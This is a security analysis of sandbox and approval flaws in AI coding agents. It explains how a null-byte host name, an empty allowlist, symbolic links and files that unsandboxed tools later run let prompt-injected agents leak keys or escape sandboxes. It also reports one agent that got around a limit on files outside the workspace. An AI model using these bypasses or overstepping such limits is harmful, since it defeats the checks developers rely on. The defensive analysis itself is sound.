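A sandbox can contain some of the damage. Codex has one by default, so a sandboxed command that gets past its denylist still cannot write outside the workspace, though it could read a file that the developer wanted to protect. According to a copy of opencode's *Security*, opencode has no sandbox, and users who need isolation should run it in a container. Whether Claude Code runs in a sandbox depends on each developer's settings. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 53% restrict their agents' access, but this figure does not separate sandboxes from other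 restrictions.

### The 93% approval rate

Chen and Lin argue that asking the developer about unlisted commands offers little protection, because users approve 93% of requests to run commands. They conclude that most of the protection has to come from the denylist. The figure comes from Anthropic, which says users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but those prompts cover file changes as well as commands. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size or the period measured.

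Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all prompts, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97% and acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The same announcement gives much better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. But even if developers working on their own code refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous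 commands.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This is partly because of the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports, notes that the prompts show commands but not their effects on files. The developer sees the same text that a denylist rule would match, and has to work out from it what the command does.

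Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode by default. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, so a gap in a denylist matters less for users on those plans than it did when the study appeared. Such a gap matters most in the mode that skips approval, where a command that gets past the denylist may face no further check if there is no sandbox. As of June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in that mode.

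## Claude Code's network sandbox: a host name read in two ways

Claude Code's sandbox limits which hosts an agent can send data to, whichever program makes the request. A denylist would work poorly for this because so many programs can open a network connection. Two faults undermined the limit between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, a setting meant to allow no hosts allowed all of them. In the other, the filter and the operating system treated the same host name as ending at different points.

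### The proxy

Anthropic documented the design when it released the sandbox on 20 October 2025. Sandboxed commands reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that passes on network requests for others. It runs on the developer's machine but outside the sandbox. Suppose the developer has allowed `pypi.org`, a site for Python packages, and the agent runs an installer:

1. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`.
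2. The proxy compares the name with the developer's list of allowed domains.
3. If the name matches, the operating system looks up its numerical address and the proxy connects.
4. If it doesn't match, the proxy blocks the connection or Claude Code asks the developer about the new domain.

The same limits apply to every script and process that the command starts. Anthropic says that in auto mode, the model lists the hosts a command needs, and the reviewing model evaluates them together with the command.

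Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to limit both files and the network. Without the network limit, a misled agent could send out the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Without the file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. In the Codex working-directory flaw, the file limits failed and the network block held. In Claude Code, the network limit failed instead, so a sandboxed command could have sent out any file it could read.

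### An empty list that allowed every host

Claude Code's sandbox uses an open-source library, sandbox-runtime. According to Anthropic's documentation for the library, an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access. The code checked whether the list had any entries and used the result to decide both whether to start the filtering proxy and whether to restrict the network at all. When the list was empty, it was reasonable not to start the proxy, which had no domains to check against, but the code also left the network unrestricted.

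| List of allowed domains | Intended result | Result before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Every host allowed | Every host allowed |
| Empty | No host allowed | Every host allowed |
| `example.com` | Only `example.com` allowed | Only `example.com` allowed |

Anthropic's fix gave each decision its own variable. The restriction now applies whenever the user has configured any network settings, and the proxy starts only if there are domains to compare. OpenAI had fixed Codex's working-directory flaw in much the same way.

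A developer could easily have tested for this fault, CVE-2025-66479, by setting an empty list, having a sandboxed command request any ordinary web page, and checking whether the page arrived. GitLab, whose Duo Agent Platform uses the same library, recommends such testing and shows users how to build a job that prints evidence of what its sandbox blocks. GitLab's sandbox can fail to start, for example because the job lacks a system privilege. The job then runs unprotected, with only a warning in its log, unless an administrator has set it to fail.

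### Where the name ended

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, published details of the host-name flaw in May 2026. It affected lists with a wildcard entry such as `*.example.com`, which covers every host whose name ends in `.example.com`.

The disagreement concerned the null byte, which some programs treat as the end of a text. Others store the text's length and read a null byte as one more character. Consider a text made up of `red`, a null byte and `blue`:

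| How the program finds the end | What it reads | Does the text end in `blue`? |
|---|---|---|
| By the stored length | All eight characters | Yes |
| By the null byte | `red` | No |

A check that uses the stored length and approves any text ending in `blue` may approve text that the next program treats as `red`. Claude Code's filter read the full length of a host name, while the operating system stopped at the null byte. The ending that matched the wildcard could therefore come after the null byte, where the operating system ignored it, and the proxy would connect to a host the developer had never allowed. An entry without a wildcard was presumably safe, because the filter would have compared the whole name and found a difference.

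The requests used SOCKS5, a standard protocol for asking a proxy to make a connection. SOCKS5 gives the length of a host name before the name itself, so a null byte can appear inside the name, and the proxy has to reject it.

Let *r* be the host name in a request, f(*r*) the host the filter reads in it, g(*r*) the host the operating system looks up, and *A* the set of allowed hosts. The filter checks that f(*r*) ∈ *A*, but the developer needs g(*r*) ∈ *A*. The second follows from the first only if f(*r*) = g(*r*) for every request the proxy accepts.

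A safe proxy would work like this:

```
host = parse_host_name(request)
if host is not valid: refuse
if host is not allowed: refuse
connect(host)
```

Using the same value for the check and the connection is necessary but not sufficient. In Guan's account, the filter and the operating system received the same text but interpreted it differently. The parser must therefore accept only names that every later program will interpret the same way. Ordinary host names need only letters, digits, hyphens and dots, so the parser can allow those characters and reject all others.

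Validation alone is not enough either. If the proxy removed any forbidden characters, checked the cleaned name and then connected using the original request, the filter would have approved a name that the proxy never used.

The parser should also convert host names to a standard form. `Example.com` and `example.com` are the same host, and a filter that treated them differently could miss a denylist entry. Canonical paths solve the same problem for files.

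### How long the faults lasted

Both faults were present from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025. Anthropic fixed the empty-list fault 37 days later, on 26 November, in Claude Code 2.0.55. The host-name fault lasted about five and a half months and, by Guan's count, affected about 130 versions.

Sources disagree about which version fixed the bypass. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan gives 2.1.90, released in April 2026. Anthropic told the outlet that it published the fix in sandbox-runtime on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Anthropic is probably right, since it knows which version of the library it put in each release. Both accounts have the fix in place by 2.1.90, so a team reviewing old records can treat any earlier version as suspect with little extra work.

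Neither fault by itself gave an outsider access to a developer's machine. An attacker still had to get a hostile command into the sandbox, most likely through prompt injection. Guan had already demonstrated one such attack, Comment and Control, which used text planted in GitHub comments and pull request titles to take over several coding agents, including Claude Code Security Review. Combined with the host-name flaw, this attack could have sent out the passwords and access tokens that such agents often hold.

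### Fixes that users did not hear about

Guan objects to how Anthropic announced both repairs. CVE-2025-66479 names only the library, and Claude Code received neither a CVE nor an advisory of its own. The host-name flaw had no CVE, and Guan says the release notes did not mention it. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports Guan's complaint that Anthropic had silently fixed a sandbox bypass for the second time in five months.

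Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found and fixed the host-name flaw before Guan's report arrived. The report reached Anthropic on 3 April, three days after the release of 2.1.88, which supports that claim, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. But fixing the flaw first doesn't explain why Anthropic told users nothing, since a flaw exposes users just as much whether the vendor or an outsider finds it.

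Lyons describes Guan as the finder of both flaws, but the advisory for the empty-list fault thanks a GitHub user called bendrucker. According to Guan's own timeline, bendrucker raised the problem on 18 November and Guan reported it independently three days later.

According to Guan, Anthropic declined to request a separate CVE for Claude Code because the cause was in the sandbox-runtime library. An advisory for the library makes some sense, since it can reach all the other companies that build on it, such as GitLab. It is much less useful to someone who only uses Claude Code.

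CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), a copy of the advisory, says the library did not properly enforce its network limits when a policy listed no allowed domains, and gives 0.0.16 as the fixed version. It doesn't mention Claude Code, so Claude Code users would have had to know that the product contained the library and then work out which of its releases included version 0.0.16. The release notes for 2.0.55 were little help because they described a change to how the proxy looked up names. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the severity as 1.8 out of 10, which would have given users little reason to investigate.

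Automatic updates fixed the program for many users, but a team could not learn from an update that its past work had been exposed. In Guan's words, a team with the affected setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". Such a team might have wanted to search its network records for unexpected connections and replace any passwords that sandboxed commands could read.

Users could learn even less about the host-name flaw, because the only record was the change to the library's public code. That change appeared four days before the fixed release of Claude Code, so anyone watching the repository could have noticed the flaw before users had the fix.

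Guan's complaint about notice to users is stronger than the one about CVE numbers, because a short entry in Claude Code's release notes naming the affected setting and versions would have given them most of what they needed, even without a separate CVE.

### Docker Sandboxes: approved destinations that the proxy ignored

A proxy can also control where a password or key goes. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine and keeps the developer's API keys for services such as Anthropic or GitHub outside it. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a proxy on the developer's computer replaces the placeholder with the real key before forwarding the request.

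Developers can add *kits*, which are packaged agent configurations, some of them from third parties. A kit declares which service it needs and which domains should receive the key. The first time a developer runs such a kit, Docker asks for approval and records the service and its domains. According to its documentation, Docker asks again if the kit later requests a domain that the approval doesn't cover.

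That prompt did not appear. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, reports that a kit could get one legitimate approval and then use an update to send the developer's real key to an attacker. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's matching description, in which the software recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them when the proxy inserted a key for a third-party kit.

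Suppose a developer approves a kit that drafts release notes, and the record allows its Anthropic key to go to `api.anthropic.com`. An update then changes the destination in the kit's configuration.

| What the proxy should check | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer approved this service? | Checked | Checked |
| Has the developer approved this destination? | Not checked | Checked |

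The kit's own rules still limited where the key could go, but the kit's author wrote those rules and could change them. As with Codex's working directory, an untrusted party controlled a value meant to set the limit. Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*, adds that the approval applied to a service name, such as "anthropic", and not to a particular kit or version.

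The virtual machine worked as intended. The agent never saw the key and did not need to escape, because the trusted program outside the sandbox sent the key for it. Testing only for escapes from the virtual machine would have missed the flaw.

The flaw affected 13 built-in services in versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026. The attack worked only if a developer had already approved the service and then launched the altered kit. According to PCQuest, Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test Anthropic key, and the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

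According to the Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* (IT之家), version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations separately for API keys and for OAuth, a method of signing in without a stored key. It also treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing, so an empty list permits nothing, a rule that sandbox-runtime had implemented incorrectly.

Docker rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10, while Faisal reports that Endor Labs rated it 8.2. Docker counted no harm to other systems in its score. That seems lenient, because a stolen GitHub token may give an attacker access to a company's private code.

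Docker's notice was nevertheless more useful than Anthropic's because its CVE names the product people use, the affected versions and the conditions for an attack. Docker had given the same kinds of details in June for a flaw that let name lookups bypass the network allowlist (OSV, *CVE-2026-12039*, 2026).

Even with a clear notice, Docker's users may be unable to tell whether their keys were stolen. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the log recorded an ordinary permitted connection without showing that the proxy had inserted a key. SC Media advises developers to replace their keys if they find suspicious activity. Since the log cannot rule out a theft, anyone who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version would be safer replacing their keys even if they find nothing suspicious.

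## GhostApproval: file paths that lead outside the project

In six coding assistants, a developer could approve an edit to one file while the assistant changed another. This resembles a fault in Claude Code's proxy, which could approve one host name and connect to a different host. Wiz's *GhostApproval* described the file fault on 8 July 2026 in Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions that Google, which makes Antigravity, also owns Wiz.

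In Wiz's tests, an apparently ordinary settings file in the project was a symbolic link to a file elsewhere on the computer, so the assistant's edit changed that other file. Some files outside a project control who can log in or what the shell runs at startup, so an attacker who can change them may be able to take over the computer.

The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reported no sign of real attacks. It also noted that Adversa AI had described the same pattern in May, under the name SymJack, in six agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. Programmers have known about this kind of flaw since the early days of Unix. In IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks*, Wiz researcher Maor Dokhanian suggests that vendors racing each other overlook such basic problems.

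### Two faults behind one approval

Suppose a developer working in `/home/ana/shop` has created a harmless symbolic link there from `docs/notes.md` to `/home/ana/journal/notes.md`. When the model calls a tool to edit `docs/notes.md`, the path appears to be inside the workspace, but the file is outside it.

A harness may check the path without resolving it and wrongly treat the edit as inside the workspace. It may also copy the path from the tool call into the approval dialog, so the developer sees `docs/notes.md` and never learns about the journal.

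Fixing only one of these faults leaves a gap. If the harness resolves the path for its own check but not for the dialog, it will correctly request approval but show the wrong file. If it resolves the path only for the dialog, a harness that allows edits inside the workspace without approval will never open the dialog, because the unresolved path appears to be inside the workspace.

The unresolved path is easiest to see in open-source code. In *fix(security): follow symlinks in workspace boundary check*, a change proposed for the coding agent Zoo Code, proyectoauraorg (2026) explains that the function for detecting paths outside the workspace resolved "." and ".." but did not follow symbolic links. A developer could easily mistake this for a complete check because the result looks like a clean, full path.

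Wiz's clearest example of a misleading dialog came from Claude Code. The model's reasoning identified the apparent settings file as a configuration file for the zsh shell, but the dialog named only `project_settings.json` as the file to edit. Amazon Q's model also identified the link, and Augment's identified the file behind it. The harness can find where a path leads without relying on the model, by resolving it through the operating system.

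### When the path cannot be resolved

Wiz found that Cursor showed the link's name and wrote to the real target after the developer clicked Accept. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor resolved the path before a write, but when that failed, it used the original path and wrote without approval. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), a report from Cato AI Labs, gives the same explanation. Cato had reported the flaw eight days before Wiz did. Cursor's advisory credits both teams, so they may have reached the same faulty check in different ways.

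Agents often create new files, and the path to a file that does not exist yet can fail to resolve. Cursor presumably added its fallback so that such writes would work, but it also made the check approve any other path it could not resolve.

Google's Gemini CLI had a similar gap. An earlier fix had stopped the agent from reading outside the workspace, but it did not fully resolve paths to files that did not exist, so the agent could still write outside the workspace. The developer scidomino (2025) submitted a fix for this in August 2025, three months before Google released Antigravity.

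Cursor 3.0 blocks a write if it cannot resolve the path, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-50549*, an AI-generated summary of the advisory. Blocking is the safer default as long as the harness has another way to handle new files.

### Writing first and asking afterwards

Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the developer could approve or reject the edit. Amazon Q then offered to undo it, and Windsurf showed Accept and Reject buttons. Augment showed no dialog for reads or writes. When Wiz linked a project file to fake Amazon credentials, Augment read them and displayed them in the chat.

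Writing an edit to disk before asking for approval is convenient for ordinary code, because the developer can see the change and try it out before deciding. This is safe only if the edit has no effect until someone accepts it. That is often true of a source file, but a program may read a login or startup file at any moment, and undoing the edit does not reverse what the program has already done. Showing the right path in the dialog would not have solved this problem, because the dialog appeared after the file was written.

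### A correct check, in order

A harness that edits files directly needs four steps:

1. Resolve the path, including any links among its parent folders. For a new file, resolve the nearest folder that exists and add the rest of the name. A link whose target is missing is still a link, so the harness must not treat it as a new file. If any part cannot be resolved, refuse the write.
2. Compare the result with the canonical path of the workspace, one folder at a time. Comparing only the opening characters would accept `/home/ana/shop-old/notes.md`, because it begins with `/home/ana/shop`.
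3. Show the developer the resolved path, with a clear warning if it is outside the workspace, and wait for an answer.
4. Write to the same file that the first three steps examined.

In the example, step 1 produces `/home/ana/journal/notes.md`, step 2 finds that this path is outside `/home/ana/shop`, and step 3 shows the developer the journal file. The developer made the link on purpose, so they may well approve.

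Wiz's advice to vendors covers the first three steps but not the fourth, and adds that agents should write nothing to disk before the user approves. The list also deals only with links, although a protected file can have other kinds of alternative names, as Palo Alto Networks later found in an audit of more than twenty products.

Refusing every link that leaves the workspace would be easier, but developers use such links for shared folders and installed packages. In the forum thread *Cursor doesn't follow symlinks*, a user describes an agent that could not open a file in a linked folder and created a different file instead. Asking the user about the link's real target would have been more useful than failing.

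The comparison in step 2 also needs a clear workspace boundary. In *"Agent Non-Workspace File Access" needed for the agent to work*, an Antigravity user complains that the meaning of "workspace" in the product is unclear. The user also says the agent eventually worked around the limit on outside files while the setting was still in force.

### Between the check and the write

A path can lead to a different file after the harness has checked it. Suppose `docs/current` is a link to `docs/v3` at the time of the check. While the approval dialog is open, a build script points the link at a folder outside the project. The developer approves an edit to `docs/v3/index.md`, but if the harness then uses the original path, `docs/current/index.md`, it changes a file outside the project.

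Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. In most programs the gap between check and use lasts a fraction of a second, but a coding agent may wait minutes for a developer to return. Other commands running in the workspace could change links there during that time. A sandbox does not prevent this, because it must let those commands write to the project.

Saving the resolved path and using it for the write helps, but someone could still replace a folder in that path with a link. A *file handle*, the reference that the operating system gives a program when it opens a file, is more reliable because it still refers to the same file if the link changes. The harness can open the file without altering it, get its location from the operating system, show that location to the developer and then write through the handle.

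But a handle left open for several minutes may refer to an old copy of the file, because many editors save a file by replacing it with a new copy. The harness can instead record the file's identity, open the path again after approval and refuse to write if the identity has changed. Claude Code does something similar when it confirms that an approved path still leads to the same place. A new file doesn't exist yet, so the harness has to keep a handle to its folder instead. Linux can also refuse to open any path that leads out of a folder the program specifies.

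A sandboxed process can also create a link that a process outside the sandbox then follows. Vulners' *CVE-2026-39861* describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.64 in which an unsandboxed process could follow a link and write outside the workspace. If one part of a product can create links, any part with wider permissions needs to check every path again.

### What the vendors did

| Assistant | What the developer saw in Wiz's test | Vendor's response | Fix | CVE |
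|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option after the write | Accepted the report | Language server 1.69.0, 27 May 2026 | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | The link's name | Accepted the report | Version 3.0, 2 April 2026 | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Antigravity | The link's name | Accepted the report | 22 May 2026 | Pending in July |
| Claude Code | The link's name | Rejected it as outside the threat model | Warning in 2.1.32, 5 February 2026, according to Anthropic | None listed |
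| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged receipt | None announced by 8 July | None listed |
| Augment | No dialog | Acknowledged receipt | None announced by 8 July | None listed |

Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June. According to Ravia's more detailed timeline, Cursor released the fix in version 3.0 on 2 April, confirmed on 1 June that this version contained it, and received the CVE on 5 June. Users who postponed the April update therefore had no public warning for at least two months that it fixed a critical flaw.

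Amazon gave its users better information than Anthropic did. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists both the faulty language server and the plugins that contain it, with a fixed version for each. Anthropic's advisory for its sandbox library had left users to work out the library's connection to Claude Code themselves. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) rates the severity of the Amazon flaw at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for Cursor's flaw in NVD.

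Neither Augment nor Windsurf has clearly announced a fix since July. Releasebot's *Augment Code Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's notes, lists no fix for links in the period from 13 August to 7 October. On 14 September, Augment's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors began asking for approval before the agent reads files that look sensitive, such as private keys. This covers part of what Wiz demonstrated, but only if the extensions check the file the link points to instead of the link's name, and it does not cover writes.

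Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, now has an editor called Devin Desktop, which treats Windsurf's settings folder as a legacy location. Its pre-release notes from 10 September to 2 December list no fix for links (Devin, 2026). Since 17 October, the agent has written edits directly to files by default, although a setting restores the marked-up changes for review. Later that month, Devin repaired missing Allow and Reject buttons for multi-file edits, so some requests still wait for an answer. Either company could have fixed the fault without announcing it. Until one of them says so, The Hacker News' July advice against using these assistants on untrusted repositories still makes sense.

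### Does approval make the developer responsible?

Anthropic answered Wiz within a day. It said the report "falls outside our current threat model" because the developer had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the folder, and then approved the edit.

There is a serious argument for this. A project that a developer trusts can often run code on their computer through its tests and build scripts, so a hostile project may be able to do harm without a link. A vendor also has to say where its protection ends, and the moment a developer trusts a folder is at least a clear boundary.

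Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had added a warning about links to the edit dialog on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42 in its results, which is later than 2.1.32, the version Anthropic says had the warning. If Wiz tested 2.1.42, the warning must have missed this case. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

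Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information, and calls consent to a misleading dialog "formally present but substantively empty". This seems right about the edit, since a developer who agrees to change `project_settings.json` has not agreed to change a file the dialog didn't show. Wiz also points out that Google, Amazon and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. That is weaker support, because vendors may fix something for many reasons and Google owns Wiz.

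The argument that the developer trusted the folder is harder to dismiss, but that folder was `shop`, and the write landed outside it. Claude Code also keeps asking about edits after the developer has trusted the folder, which would be pointless if trust already covered them. Amazon took a different view of trust when it fixed and issued a CVE for a second flaw in its bulletin (CVE-2026-12957), which works only after the user has trusted the workspace.

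Other vendors have used arguments like Anthropic's. Cursor at first rejected Cato's report because Cursor's threat model did not include misuse of MCP servers, and reopened it only after Cato went to the security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Manifold Security later found that Cursor's command-line agent could run a repository's commands before asking about trust. Cursor changed this within three days but closed the report as merely informative, partly because the user had to clone or open the repository first. It published no advisory. When a vendor decides that a flaw is outside its threat model, people running an old version may therefore never learn that they should update.

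*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and Microsoft had declined reports about files that a local page could read, again because the developer had trusted the project. Gal Weizman of Forever Security answered that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". If that is true, clicking "Trust" shows that a developer wanted to start work, but is little evidence of whether they had examined the project.

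An accurate dialog would make clear who approved what, but it would not stop most bad edits. In Anthropic's experiment, few of the paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, even though the prompt showed it in full. A path to an unfamiliar configuration file is probably harder to judge. A harness would do better to refuse writes to the few files that control logins, shell startup and the agent's own settings, and let the developer edit them by hand.

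## Pillar's seven findings: permitted files that other programs later run

A harness can resolve every path correctly, keep every write inside the workspace and still let a misled agent run programs outside the sandbox. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity under the title *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. In four of them, the agent only wrote files inside the workspace, and the harm came later, when a program outside the sandbox acted on those files. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that another company, Cymulate, had described this pattern earlier in the year, but Pillar showed how many products shared it.

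### What the agent runs, what it writes and what the computer trusts

Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers: the programs the agent can run, the files it can write in the workspace, and what unsandboxed programs on the same computer later do with those files.

Suppose an agent sets up a Python project in `shop`. The sandbox restricts the installer that the agent runs and keeps the new files inside `shop`. The developer's editor then runs a program it finds in that folder to check which version of Python the project uses. The editor is outside the sandbox, so neither restriction applies to that program. Checking the path in the agent's tool call would not have helped, because the path was permitted.

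Pillar sorts its findings into four failure modes. The table gives their status, with GitHub's advisory numbers (GHSA) where they exist.

| Finding | Product | Failure mode | Status | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox profile that allows by default | Antigravity | Denylist too short for the operating system | Downgraded; no fix on record | None listed |
| Access to Docker's local service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Powerful service outside the sandbox | Fixed in Cursor; "informational" at OpenAI; documented behaviour for Gemini CLI | GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc (Cursor) |
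| Python environment | Cursor | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed | GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c |
| Git settings under another name | Cursor | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 | CVE pending in July |
| Git commands trusted by name | Codex CLI | Allowlist of command names | Fixed in 0.95.0 | CVE pending in July |
| Hook settings | Cursor | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 | GHSA-pc9j-3qc2-95wv (CVE-2026-48124) |
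| Task file | Antigravity, Secure Mode | Project configuration that acts as code | Downgraded; strict mode has asked first since 2.1.1 | None listed |

Some summaries are more reassuring than this. Pillar's overview lists the Docker finding as fixed, and Techzine repeats that, although only Cursor is known to have fixed it in response to the report. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors have patched. The four products come from only three vendors, so that count would have to include Google.

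### A settings file, from the side of the program that reads it

Cursor can read hook settings written for Claude Code. Suppose `shop` has a hook that formats the code whenever the agent finishes a turn. When the turn ends, Cursor's hook engine opens the settings file, finds the command listed for that event and runs it with the developer's permissions.

The hook engine knows where the file is and what it contains, but not who wrote it. A hook that the developer added last month looks the same as one that the agent added a minute ago. This mattered less when people wrote these files and colleagues reviewed the changes. With an agent in the project, every component can do its job correctly and still produce the wrong result:

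| Component | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path check | Is the file inside the workspace? | Yes |
| Sandbox | May this process write there? | Yes |
| Hook engine | Is there a command for the end of the turn? | Yes |

None of these programs checks whether the command came from someone entitled to run it outside the sandbox. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) showed that in Cursor 2.4.37 a sandboxed agent could create the settings file itself, and Cursor would then run the command without asking. Cohen attributes this partly to compatibility. A vendor tends to protect its own settings folder but treat another product's folder as ordinary project data, even when its software runs commands from both.

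NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* says the flaw let these commands run "without dedicated user approval". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5 out of 10 and says it could also persist across turns. One successful prompt injection could therefore still have an effect after the planted text was gone. INCIBE published its entry on 15 June, more than ten weeks after Cursor released the fixed version.

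### Protecting a file by its name

Cursor's sandbox already blocked writes to `.git/config`, because a repository's settings can name programs for Git to run. But the rule covered only the usual path, and Git can keep those settings in a folder with a different name, as Cohen (2026) points out in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*. Cursor's Git extension looked for new repositories and ran `git status` in them outside the sandbox, so Git could start whatever program the settings named. To prevent this, the rule had to cover any file that Git would treat as its settings.

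The Python finding has a similar cause. Cursor comes with an extension that runs each copy of Python it finds in a project to learn its version. Developers usually keep that copy in a folder called `.venv`, but blocking writes to `.venv` would not be enough. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, found that the extension recognises these folders by their contents, whatever their names.

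Antigravity's list of protected names was missing an entry. Antigravity builds on the editor VS Code, which can run a saved command, called a task, when a developer opens a folder. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Antigravity's file tools blocked writes to `.git` and to several sensitive files in `.vscode`, but not to the file that defines tasks. Secure Mode did not stop the task because the editor ran it, not the agent's sandboxed terminal. The agent could also write the setting that let tasks start without a prompt, so an untrusted party could change the restriction itself, as in the Codex working-directory flaw.

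### Why access to Docker can undo a sandbox

Docker runs programs in containers. Its command-line tool mostly passes requests to a background service through a *socket*, a connection point for programs on the same computer. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that this service runs as root, the account with full control of the system, and can share any folder on the computer with a container. Docker's documentation therefore warns that only trusted users should control the service. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs the service in a virtual machine that can still reach the user's home folder.

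An agent that can use Docker's socket can get Docker to open or change files that the sandbox blocks. The sandbox restricts what the agent's own processes may request from the kernel, but Docker's service runs outside the sandbox. Pillar found this problem in three products whose sandboxes all denied everything by default, so the stricter default did not prevent it.

Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to the Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI teams, as described in *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026). Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that Codex's behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but declined to request a CVE because the exposure depended on the user's configuration. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. According to MCP Directory's *Antigravity 2.0* (2026), Google planned to withdraw Gemini CLI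 from personal users on 18 June, so the team's reply now matters mainly to companies.

OpenAI's point about configuration is fair, because the attack on Codex worked only with network access on, which is not the default. OpenAI also said that Codex now denies access to local sockets unless the user's profile allows a specific one. Lisichkin's test turned on general network access without naming a socket, so OpenAI may have added the stricter rule after the test. The rule is sensible either way, because a developer who allows network access to download packages is unlikely to expect it to expose their home folder too.

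The documentation is a weaker answer because it helps only people who read it before changing the setting. AkitaOnRails describes a sandbox tool with a better default. It now leaves Docker access off until the user turns it on, and shows a warning when they do. The drawback is that the agent needs extra permission to use containers, for example to start a test database.

### Google's downgrades

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid and praised their quality, but lowered their severity ratings because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For the sandbox profile flaw, it said an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository containing planted instructions. Techzine attributes both downgrades to this reasoning.

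The attack in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) required Secure Mode to be off, the terminal sandbox to be on and commands to be set to run without approval. Lisichkin says that Secure Mode was on by default, so the user would have had to turn it off. In the Secure Mode finding, the attack worked only if the model followed the planted instructions and the developer then reopened the project. Severity ratings normally take such conditions into account, and giving a flaw a lower rating does not mean denying that it exists.

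Pillar replies that the conditions are part of ordinary use. People choose automatic approval when they get tired of clicking, and the users most exposed to the profile flaw had turned on the sandbox for protection. The Next Web also reports Pillar's argument that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents bring.

Google's rating is defensible for the profile flaw, because probably only a minority of users have the required combination of settings. It is harder to defend for the Secure Mode flaw, because developers reopen projects all the time and a restricted mode is meant for cases where someone has already misled the model. If needing a prompt injection made a flaw minor, most of the flaws in these products would be minor. Cursor's hook flaw also needed a prompt injection, and Cursor rated it as high severity in its advisory, though that flaw did not require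 the project to be reopened.

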